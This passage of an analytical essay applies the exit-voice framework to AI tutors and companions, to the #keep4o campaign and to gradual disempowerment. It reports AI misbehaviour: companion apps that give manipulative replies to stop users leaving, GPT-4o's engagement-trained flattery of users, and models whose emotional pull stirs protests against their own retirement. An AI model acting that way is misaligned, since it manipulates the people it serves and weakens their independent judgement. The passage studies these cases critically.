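These people got something they wanted by leaving, because Anthropic had taken a different position on the military deal. Leaving would help the parents less if every AI tutor flattered children because children like it. The parents would then be like Hirschman's customers, who switch between equally poor suppliers.

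Someone who has used a chatbot for a year may also hesitate to leave behind everything it has stored about them. Rivals have made it easier to transfer this information. Google's *Import from other AI platforms to Gemini Apps* explains how to move a full chat history from ChatGPT or Claude to Gemini. Engadget's *Here's how to switch from ChatGPT to Claude without losing any information* describes a simpler method: ChatGPT summarises what it has saved, and the user pastes the summary into Claude. But Times of AI's *Google Gemini Can Now Import Your ChatGPT and Claude Chats* reports that Google launched its import tools everywhere except the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK.

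Stored history probably matters little when replacing an AI maths tutor, since a new one can find out in an hour what a child doesn't understand about fractions. An AI companion is harder to replace because people can become attached to the way a particular model talks, and a file of old chats doesn't include the model.

People with the right equipment can avoid this problem by using an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download. No company can withdraw a copy that is on somebody's computer. But few families will want to run one, and those who do will have nobody to complain to if it teaches badly.

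### Companions that ask people to stay

Some companion apps put pressure on people who try to end a conversation. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) tested six popular apps. They had an AI model chat briefly with a companion and then say goodbye, 200 times per app. Across five of the apps, 37% of the replies to these goodbyes were manipulative. Some companions pleaded that they needed the user, and others pretended to grab the user's arm. The sixth, a wellbeing app, gave no manipulative replies.

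The researchers then had 1,161 adults talk to a companion for 15 minutes and say goodbye. People who got an ordinary farewell stayed for another 16 seconds on average, while those whose companion said it had one more thing to tell them stayed for 98 seconds. They were curious, but they weren't enjoying themselves any more than the others.

Staying for another minute is very different from failing to cancel a subscription, so a further experiment is more relevant to exit. In it, 1,137 people read one of these farewells and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app. The pleading and the arm-grabbing raised the average rating from 46 to 70 and 74 respectively, on a 100-point scale. The promise of one more thing didn't raise it, although it had kept people talking longest. Users might therefore punish a company for crude manipulation but not notice the kind that is best at keeping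 them talking.

### What companies learn from conversations

A school needs letters to find out what a family thinks, but an AI company can store every conversation and see who comes back the next day. The company may receive complaints that no longer reach the school. A child who tells an AI tutor that the teacher rushed through fractions has also told the company, which has little reason to tell the head teacher.

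Analysing conversations gives the company a great deal of feedback without giving users a say. Parents who write a letter choose its subject and can ask for a reply, whereas people whose conversations a company analyses don't choose the question or how the company uses the answer, and they may not know that anyone has looked.

User feedback misled OpenAI in April 2025, when it updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, using a training method that rewarded answers people had marked with a thumbs-up. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) concedes that this probably helped make the model flatter users and encourage their doubts and anger. Before the release, the company had tested the update on a small number of users, who preferred it and were more likely to come back each day, according to employees interviewed by Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) in *What OpenAI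 Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. Staff responsible for the chatbot's tone thought something was wrong, but OpenAI released the update.

Users complained at once, and OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days after completing its release. Voice had corrected a mistake that usage figures had encouraged, but only partly, because OpenAI went back to a March version that its chief executive, Sam Altman, said was also too sycophantic.

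A company can find a problem in its conversation logs only if it searches for it. In March, Sam Altman and other OpenAI leaders received strange emails from people who believed that ChatGPT understood them as nobody ever had. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI was then searching conversations for problems such as fraud, but not for psychological distress. It later estimated that 0.07% of users, or about 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. At that rate, a trial of the update on 10,000 users would include only seven such people, and if they came back every day, they would make the update look more successful.

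### The campaign to keep GPT-4o

In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 for most users. People protested on the social network X under the hashtag #keep4o, and within days OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying customers. This is the best-documented case of users changing an AI company's decision.

For *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, Lai (2026) collected 1,482 English-language posts with the hashtag from 6 to 14 August. Two researchers read all of them and agreed on ten categories. About 27% of the posts expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, and 13% said people depended on it for work or other practical tasks. Some posts fitted both categories, but most fitted none of the ten. One person had lost GPT-4o as a partner in a creative business. Another had a companion called Rui and wrote that without GPT-4o, "he's not Rui".

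Many users were angry about how OpenAI had made the change. "I want to be able to pick who I talk to," one wrote. Lai used word-matching software to test whether losing this choice had turned private grief into a demand for rights. Of the 72 posts with explicit language about lost choice, 31% also used the language of rights, compared with 15% of other posts. Nearly all of the difference came from 31 posts with words such as "forced", so this is weak evidence that losing the choice caused the demand for rights.

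A larger study of the campaign, covering a longer period, is Wu's *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026), which collected 61,846 posts in 38 languages between August 2025 and March 2026 and used a small AI model to sort them. Of the posts that made a demand, 46% called for OpenAI to explain its decisions, respond to users or take responsibility, and 42% called for access to GPT-4o. Only 2% of all classifiable posts were mainly about alternatives. However, people who had happily switched to another model had little reason to post under #keep4o, and Wu had not finished checking how reliably the AI had sorted the posts.

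Lai uses Hirschman to explain why so many people protested instead of leaving. They thought of their companion as part of OpenAI's system, so no other company could offer it. That fits Hirschman's original idea that people speak up when they can't leave. But the exit-voice game predicts that a company will ignore people who can't leave, and OpenAI didn't ignore them. It may have been unable to tell which subscribers would really cancel, or it may have decided that their complaints were reasonable.

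The success was temporary. In September, OpenAI confirmed that ChatGPT could switch models during sensitive or emotional conversations, whatever model the user had chosen. Altman had promised "plenty of notice" before any retirement (TechBriefly, 2026), but on 29 January 2026 the company gave 15 days' notice that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT on 13 February. OpenAI (2026) said that the earlier feedback had shaped its newer models and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day, which Fortune (2026) put at about 100,000 people. The percentage understates how many people wanted the model, because OpenAI had restored it only for paying customers.

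The users gained six months with GPT-4o and some influence over its successors. They may also have won later users better notice. In May 2026, OpenAI gave 30 days' notice before retiring one model and 90 days' before retiring another, although it didn't say that the campaign was the reason. Users never gained any control over whether a model was retired. *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (量子位, 2026) reports that by October some campaigners were asking OpenAI to release the model's weights so that they could keep it without the company's help. *OpenAI sets retirement date for GPT-5.6* (Blake, 2026) reports that in November users of a later model were making much the same complaint.

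OpenAI also had a reason to resist. A team from Common Sense Media and Stanford University found GPT-5 better than GPT-4o at recognising mental health problems. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) cites a researcher's warning that a model designed to be emotionally responsive can lead users to oppose its retirement. If so, a strong protest is poor evidence that a model is good for the protesters. But a company could use the same argument to dismiss any complaint, including one from someone who used GPT-4o to run a business.

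### Schools, therapists and AI companies

The family's formal rights depend on where they live, so this comparison uses a state school in England and a licensed therapist in the United States.

| | State school | Licensed therapist | AI company |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who can remove the people in charge?** | Governors or trustees, who usually include elected parents | A state licensing board can stop the therapist practising | The company's board, for which users have no vote |
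| **What duty of care does it owe?** | Reasonable care of pupils, and a legal duty to protect them from harm | A professional standard of care, and confidentiality | Contract and consumer law, and other duties that courts are still working out |
| **Who hears appeals?** | Governors, then central government, with independent panels for some decisions | The licensing board or a court | The company's own staff, then a regulator or court in some cases |
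| **What must it disclose?** | Inspection reports, results and information that people request by law | Fees, the kind of treatment and the limits of confidentiality | Whatever local law requires, and otherwise what the company chooses |
| **What happens if the service ends?** | The council must see that there are enough school places | Professional rules call for notice and help in finding someone else | The company usually sets the notice period, and users may be able to export their chats |

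Users' rights to hold a service to account can be worth less than they appear. A school governor may back a maths teacher without reading the parents' letter, and a licensing board may take a year to decide a complaint about a therapist. A service can also be answerable without being democratic, since patients can't vote a therapist out. In both cases, somebody outside the service can require it to explain itself.

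Courts can also hold an AI company to account. By November 2025, OpenAI faced five wrongful death lawsuits. After the parents of one teenager sued, the company acknowledged that its safeguards could weaken during long conversations, and parents can now receive an alert if their child appears to be planning self-harm. But lawsuits are expensive and usually follow a serious loss, so users are unlikely to sue over smaller failures, such as an AI tutor praising some wrong answers.

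### Responding quickly and having to answer

AI companies often respond much faster than public bodies. OpenAI withdrew a bad update within a week, while the European Commission took months over Beckett's requests for documents. A parent might reasonably prefer a company that fixes its AI tutor over a weekend to a school that sends its maths teacher for training next term.

OpenAI decided for itself when to respond to users. It restored GPT-4o in August 2025, when paying customers were angry, and retired it in February 2026, when few people still used it. A provider is accountable if people can make it explain its decisions or fix problems even when it doesn't want to. Small groups of users need this power most, because a company loses little when they leave.

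Responding to demand can also make a service worse for the people who use it. In October 2025, the head of ChatGPT told staff that OpenAI faced its greatest competitive pressure yet and that the safer chatbot wasn't connecting with users. An accompanying memo set a goal of raising daily users by 5% before the end of the year. OpenAI says people come back because ChatGPT is useful, and The Decoder reports that the company wants to help users solve problems instead of maximising engagement. Both may be true, but people also come back for flattery. A therapist whose patients booked more sessions when flattered would still have a professional duty not to flatter them.

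Premise 6 is therefore weaker for tutors than for companions and counsellors. Parents can compare a tutor's praise with their child's marks, and they lose little by switching. A counsellor is much harder to judge, because people can find a chatbot helpful without getting much better. Someone attached to a companion may also find leaving painful.

How much influence users have over an AI provider depends partly on who buys the service. OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* shows that business and education customers could keep GPT-4o in their customised chatbots until 3 April, seven weeks after everyone else lost it in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users*, organisations can also keep some older models for a limited period. If a school bought the AI tutor for its pupils, parents could complain to the head teacher about flattery, and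 the head could threaten to cancel for the whole school. A large AI company might still ignore one school, but it would find it harder to ignore an education ministry buying for thousands.

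## What the argument implies for gradual disempowerment

If every family in a town had an AI tutor and nobody wrote to the school any more, parents would lose some influence over the school, though many might not miss it. Kulveit and colleagues fear a much larger loss, in which people can no longer affect how the economy or the state treats them. They think institutions will stop needing people, whereas the argument about exit is that AI will let people do without institutions.

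### The thesis in six claims

Their case goes like this:

1. Economies, governments and cultures mostly give people what they want, but nothing guarantees it.
2. People keep these systems that way through deliberate acts, such as voting and choosing what to buy, and also because the systems can't run without human work and thought.
3. As AI takes over more of that work, both kinds of influence weaken.
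4. Some systems already reward things that are bad for people, and AI may be better than people at earning those rewards.
5. The systems affect one another, so losing influence over one makes it easier to lose influence over the rest.
6. If enough of them drift away from what people want, people could become unable to command resources or change what happens to them, and might eventually struggle to survive.

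Kulveit and colleagues distinguish explicit influence, which people exert through deliberate acts, from implicit influence, which people have because institutions need them. They think implicit influence may matter more, and that people overlook it because they have never lived without it. A ruler who orders the police to fire on a crowd has to worry that some officers will refuse, which protects even people who have no vote. Companies similarly need people to do the work and buy what they produce. If AI did the work, people would earn less and so matter less as customers.

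In these terms, a parent's letter to the school is explicit influence, and the school's need for pupils is implicit influence.

People might not notice the loss for a long time. In the milder scenario, they grow richer while having less and less say in what the economy produces. In the worse one, AI systems outbid them for land and energy, and they can no longer afford necessities.

### Two routes to a quiet departure

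Kulveit and colleagues come closest to the argument about exit when they discuss culture. They write that AI can readily supply mentorship, therapy, and the limitless affection, patience and understanding that most people can't get from others. They use this abundance to explain why people will adopt AI, and then consider what happens to culture once AI produces much of it. They don't consider what happens to the clinic or the school that people used before.

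In the exit-voice game, the gradual disempowerment argument implies a lower L (what the institution gains by keeping someone), and the argument about exit implies a higher E (what that person gets by leaving). Either change can lead a family that would have complained successfully to leave without complaining.

If only E has risen, the school may still be able to keep the family by making it easier to complain. This won't help if the school no longer needs the family either.

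A family that leaves for something better has little reason to protest. People could therefore plausibly lose influence by leaving quietly, but this also makes it harder to say who has harmed them.

Partial exit weakens feedback further. If a family relies on an AI tutor but keeps its child enrolled, the school has no reason to yield, even if L is high. A school could therefore stop listening to parents long before it stopped needing pupils.

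### Oil money and AI money

Kulveit and colleagues compare a future government funded by AI profits to a *rentier state*, which gets much of its income from a source like oil instead of from taxing its people. In their account, governments expanded schooling and political rights partly because they needed skilled workers, willing taxpayers and loyal soldiers. Rulers with oil money can keep the elite and the army loyal while asking little of everyone else, and people who pay little tax tend to participate less in politics.

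*An Exit, Voice and Loyalty Model of Politics* explains the same pattern through how much a government depends on its taxpayers. Suppose a government raises a tax from 20% to 30%, and a taxpayer who could move their money abroad objects. If the government ignores the objection, it collects 30% this year and nothing afterwards. If it backs down, it collects 20% every year. Backing down pays if

value of next year's money ÷ value of this year's ≥ 1 − 20/30 = 1/3.

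Most governments would presumably meet that condition. A government with plenty of oil money may care much less about next year's taxes, and taxpayers who can't move their money have no way to make it care more.

Clark and colleagues conclude that the share of a government's income that comes from oil should matter more than the amount. By the same reasoning, a government that got a tenth of its money from AI companies would still have to bargain with its taxpayers, but one that got nine tenths might not. They also conclude that oil mainly helps dictatorships survive, and need not undermine democracies that were already established when the money arrived, such as Canada, Norway, the United Kingdom and the United States. Wiens, Poast and Clark (2014), in *The Political Resource Curse*, likewise infer from existing theory that dependence on resource revenue makes autocracies less likely to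 become democratic.

That is some comfort to people in established democracies, but Norway's oil did not replace its police or most of its other workers. As Kulveit and colleagues point out, even totalitarian governments have needed people to run their security services. Oil states therefore don't show what happens when rulers need neither taxpayers nor police officers.

Life in a rentier state can also be comfortable. Saudi Arabia and Oman are fairly rich, but their citizens have little say in who governs them, which makes these countries a closer match for the milder version of gradual disempowerment. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) lists them with Venezuela as countries where most citizens live in abject poverty, but that isn't true of Saudi Arabia or Oman.

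Irwin and colleagues propose a tax on AI use, charged as a percentage of what the AI company bills. Countries without AI companies of their own could collect it too, because it applies where people use the AI. It is less clear whether the tax would keep a government dependent on its citizens. The government still has a reason to help people earn if they pay the tax out of their wages, but if they pay it out of state benefits, the government is only taking back money it gave them.

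Kulveit and colleagues see a similar problem with redistributing AI profits. Redistribution would protect people against the loss of their wages, but it would also give the state economic power over people who had come to depend on it.

AI makes it easier to do without a school, but it may also make it harder to threaten to leave a country. Clark and colleagues argue that economic development made governments more representative because more people acquired skills and wealth they could take elsewhere. In seventeenth-century England, the crown found the wealth of wool producers and merchants hard to count and tax, so monarchs who wanted their money had to bargain. AI could partly reverse this. An engineer whose work an AI can do has less to offer another country, and the government at home has less to fear from losing them, so in the game the engineer would stay and say nothing.

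### From schools to courts and police

An AI app can't replace a court, a police force or a tax office. People's exit from schools and clinics would therefore lead to gradual disempowerment only if the damage spread from those services to institutions that people can't leave.

Kulveit and colleagues give reasons to expect some spread between institutions. They cite the tobacco industry, which used its money over several decades to shape laws and public attitudes. An AI company that had taken over much of a country's tutoring could lobby in the same way. But this argument concerns the power of the company that gains users, and it doesn't show that a school's loss of feedback makes courts or police any worse.

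AI substitutes could also contribute to disempowerment more directly, by making people less likely to organise. Parents who meet over a bad maths teacher exchange phone numbers, and two years later they may use them to demand a safer road crossing. If each family gets an AI tutor instead, the group never forms. People who no longer rely on public services may also be less willing to fund them through tax, and a smaller budget would affect courts as well as schools.

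American research on bottled water describes a similar pattern, in which people who lose trust in their tap water also withdraw from politics, but it is uncertain whether the bad water causes the withdrawal.

There is also good reason to doubt that the damage spreads far. Someone with an AI tutor still notices when the police don't answer a call or the tax office sends the wrong bill, and has as much reason as ever to complain. AI can write the complaint, and German social courts blame AI for their growing caseloads.

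The effect on services that nobody can leave, such as courts, depends mostly on whether people learn to organise at schools and clinics and would not learn it elsewhere. Researchers could compare towns where AI tutoring spread early with similar towns where it came later, to see whether attendance at council meetings changed. At present, the step from schools to courts is the weakest part of the argument.

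### When losing influence is no loss

Some influence over institutions isn't worth keeping because the problem that made it necessary has been solved. Hartzog and Silbey (2026) mention the March of Dimes in *How AI Destroys Institutions*. This American charity was devoted to curing polio, then turned to birth defects and infant mortality after the polio vaccine succeeded. Because the vaccine worked, few Americans now need a say in how hospitals treat polio. If an AI tutor taught fractions as reliably as the vaccine prevents polio, parents would have little need for a say in how schools teach fractions.

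But a vaccinated child stays protected if the manufacturer closes, while a company can change or withdraw an AI tutor overnight. Suppose there is a 10% chance each year that a family loses its tutor and can't find another as good. Over seven years of secondary school, the chance that it would need the school's lessons again is

1 − 0.9⁷ ≈ 52%.

When parents can choose among several rival tutors, a 1% chance each year seems more realistic, or 7% over the seven years. They therefore need the school as a fallback mainly if something could affect every tutor at once, such as a steep rise in prices.

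When one family turns to an AI tutor for maths, the other twenty-nine children in the class still need the school's lessons. Parents also want more from a school than marks for their own child. They may care what it teaches about history or religion, how it deals with bullying, and what kind of neighbours its pupils become. An AI tutor doesn't give parents a say in these matters, and a family that has stopped dealing with the school over maths may find it harder to be heard on them.

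Kulveit and colleagues likewise concede that a world in which people get much of their advice and company from AI is "not obviously bad in and of itself", but they add that people would be far less able to steer how their culture changes.

### Whether failing institutions are worth saving

Hartzog and Silbey, law professors at Boston University, call AI "a death sentence for civic institutions". They use "institution" to mean the shared norms and values of a field such as medicine or education, not an organisation such as a particular hospital or school. They think AI damages institutions in three ways: people hand AI the tasks they need to practise to become experts, machines make decisions without the pauses in which somebody might object, and people interact less with each other.

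Most of this is about how organisations use AI themselves. If a clinic uses software to decide who gets an appointment, a receptionist can no longer say that a patient sounds worse than the form suggests. Staff can lose their voice in this way even if no patient leaves. Only the claim about isolation overlaps much with the argument about exit.

Their distinction between institutions and organisations is still useful. A school can close while good teaching continues at another nearby. Partial exit threatens teaching in a less visible way, because every school in a town could stay open and full while teachers gradually stopped explaining themselves to parents.

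One objection is that many institutions already work badly. In a 2026 review for Jotwell, the legal scholar Paul Horwitz discusses a reply to Hartzog and Silbey by Andrew Perlman, the dean of Suffolk University Law School. Perlman thinks they compare AI with institutions as they are meant to work rather than as they do work. Someone who can't afford a lawyer has to choose between imperfect help from AI and no help. Perlman drafted the reply with help from Claude, but that doesn't weaken his argument.

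Horwitz has more sympathy for Hartzog and Silbey, but argues that the decline they fear began before AI. One example is the New York Times in 2020, where reporters objected to how James Bennet ran the opinion pages, a separate part of the paper, and he later lost his job. Horwitz thinks Bennet should have told them to mind their own business, with the publisher's backing. On that view, the paper suffered because its leaders listened too readily. Clark and colleagues similarly note that a government may be right to ignore a demand, since some demands come from groups seeking an unfair advantage.

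A fall in complaints is therefore a loss only if the complaints were worth acting on and someone might have acted on them. If a school ignored parents' letters for ten years before AI arrived, there is little feedback left to protect, and the case for keeping children dependent on the school is weak. The case is much stronger for a school that would have given its maths teacher more training if anyone had written, and for a court, which people can't replace however badly it works.

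### Why people might resist

Gradual disempowerment requires that people let it happen. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Petr Jedlička of the Czech Academy of Sciences argues that Kulveit and colleagues include feedback that worsens the loss of influence but leave out feedback that would slow it, as people notice what is happening to them, argue about it and organise. He points to the Luddites, who broke textile machinery in 1811 and 1812, and to the American screenwriters who demanded rules on AI when they went on strike in 2023. The professionals now at risk from AI may be better able to organise than the textile workers were.

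Jedlička thinks that the expectation of very powerful AI could disrupt society before the AI exists, and calls such a break a "social singularity". A rumour that a bank is failing can similarly bring it down, because customers rush to withdraw their money. The break might lead to conflict between people whose livelihoods depend on AI and people who have lost work or independence because of it. The outcome could also differ between countries, since the European Union, the United States and China regulate AI differently. That makes a single worldwide loss of influence less likely.

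This is a fair criticism, though resistance doesn't always succeed. Jedlička acknowledges that the direct effects of machine-breaking were often short-lived. Kulveit and colleagues also ask whether people would notice the danger and work together to stop it. They answer that companies that profit from AI would use their growing wealth to influence politics and public opinion.

The criticism is weaker against the argument about exit. Screenwriters who lose work to AI know it, and so do their fellow union members, but a family whose child is finally learning fractions with an AI tutor has no such grievance and doesn't know how many of its neighbours have stopped writing to the school. If some of these families do organise, it may be to defend their AI, as users of GPT-4o did.

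### What people hand over to chatbots

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) looked for signs of disempowerment in 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, from one week in December 2025. Some of the researchers worked at Anthropic, and two had worked on the original gradual disempowerment paper.

They counted people as disempowered in a situation if they believed something false, made value judgements that weren't really their own, or acted against their values. One of their examples is a person who wants to protect a forest and asks AI to write a public comment on plans to clear it. If the comment misstates the person's position, officials receive a complaint but learn the wrong thing from it.

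A transcript rarely reveals someone's values, so Sharma and colleagues mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. One AI model removed clearly irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a stronger model rated the rest on a four-level scale from "none" to "severe". In a test, more than 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's, which is a loose standard on such a short scale.

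Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, in which Claude might have given someone a distorted view of reality, made up 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Moderate or severe potential for disempowerment of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, compared with under 1% of those about software. About 0.048% of all conversations showed signs that someone had actually adopted a false belief, and 0.018% showed signs that someone had acted against their values, for example by sending a message Claude had drafted and then regretting it. Both figures are probably too low, since people who regret something don't always come back to say so.

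Sharma and colleagues also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment got a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. They became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, but the kind of person who rates conversations may have changed in that time.

These results provide little evidence about whether institutions are losing feedback. A family whose AI tutor teaches fractions well believes nothing false and is doing what it wants, so it would count as fully empowered even if it never contacted the school again. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that losing a skill isn't always disempowering, citing people who can no longer navigate by the stars because they have GPS.

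Among people who showed moderate or severe attachment to Claude, the most common pattern was using it in place of a therapist. Some of those who relied on it heavily dismissed therapy or their families as no help, and in about a quarter of the heavy-reliance conversations, other sources of support seemed to have collapsed. These people were complaining about human services to a chatbot, and we can't tell from the transcripts whether they had ever complained to the therapist.

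### Remedies

Kulveit and colleagues write that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment. They suggest measuring how much influence people still have, requiring human oversight of important decisions, and developing AI delegates that represent people faithfully. They expect limits on AI to work mainly as stopgaps, because the incentive to evade a limit grows with the benefit people give up by obeying it.

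Keeping feedback flowing to schools and clinics is a smaller problem. The following remedies would each change a different part of the exit-voice game.

| Remedy | What it changes |
|---|---|
| Funding that follows actual use | What the institution loses through partial exit |
| Easier, better-sorted complaints | The burden of complaining, and what managers can learn from each complaint |
| Asking people why they left | What managers know |
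| AI assistants that pass on grievances | The burden of complaining, for people who have already told an AI |
| Randomly selected citizen panels | Who gets a hearing |

Funding that follows use would give a school a reason to respond to partial exit. Suppose improving the maths teaching would cost £3,000, and the school receives £300 a year for each pupil who uses its extra maths sessions. If six pupils switch to AI tutors, the school loses £1,800 a year and may do nothing. If more than ten switch, improving the teaching costs less than a year's lost funding. But when six pupils switch, the school has £1,800 less to spend on the remaining pupils. The head teacher might also find it cheaper to discourage AI tutors than to improve the lessons. This remedy suits counselling sessions and clinic appointments better than compulsory lessons, because a child can attend those lessons every day without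 learning anything.

Making it easier to complain helps least where the AI substitute works best. If better lessons from the school would be worth 1 to a family and its AI tutor is already worth 0.95, the family gains only 0.05 when the school improves. It will complain only if the effort matters less to it than that gain. Sorting complaints better doesn't persuade anyone to complain, but it does help a manager find the 80 tenants with the same broken boiler. Neither change has much effect on a landlord who would rather not know about problems.

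Asking people why they left moves most of the effort from the family to the school. Families who exit only partially have no leaving date, so the school would have to ask everyone, perhaps once a term, whether their child had to learn any of the maths elsewhere. The survey should be anonymous, because parents weaken their bargaining position by admitting they have a tutor. If 12 families out of 30 mention fractions, the head teacher knows which topic to look into. For a school that wants to teach well, this probably gives the most benefit for the effort of the five. It doesn't help when a school already knows its teaching is bad and has decided to put up with it.

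AI assistants could pass on complaints that now go no further than the chatbot. If a parent tells an AI tutor that the teacher rushed through fractions, the tutor could offer to send a note to the school. The parent should see the exact words first. The forest example shows how a draft can go wrong, and chatbots that flatter their users may exaggerate a grievance. AI companies have little reason to build this unless schools or regulators require it.

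Protecting privacy can also block feedback from small groups. Suppose the assistant passes on a problem only when at least five families agree to share it, so that nobody can guess who complained. If six families in the class have raised the problem and each has a 50% chance of agreeing, the school has only an 11% chance of hearing about it. Under the same rule and with the same odds of agreeing, if 24 patients told a chatbot that a clinic had lost their appointments, the clinic would almost certainly hear about it.

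Randomly selected panels don't rely on anyone being angry enough to complain. A panel of 20 patients would include people who had switched to AI and people who had never complained. If a fault affects one patient in ten, the chance that at least one panel member has experienced it is 88%. If it affects one in a hundred, the chance is 18%, so panels can't replace complaints about rarer problems. People who agree to take part may also differ from those who refuse, and members who all prepare by asking the same chatbot may arrive with the same opinions.

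Panels may be most useful for courts, police and tax offices, where people can't threaten to go elsewhere. To make up for that, the panels need some power. For example, if a panel can require the chief constable to answer its questions in public, the police face consequences for ignoring people.
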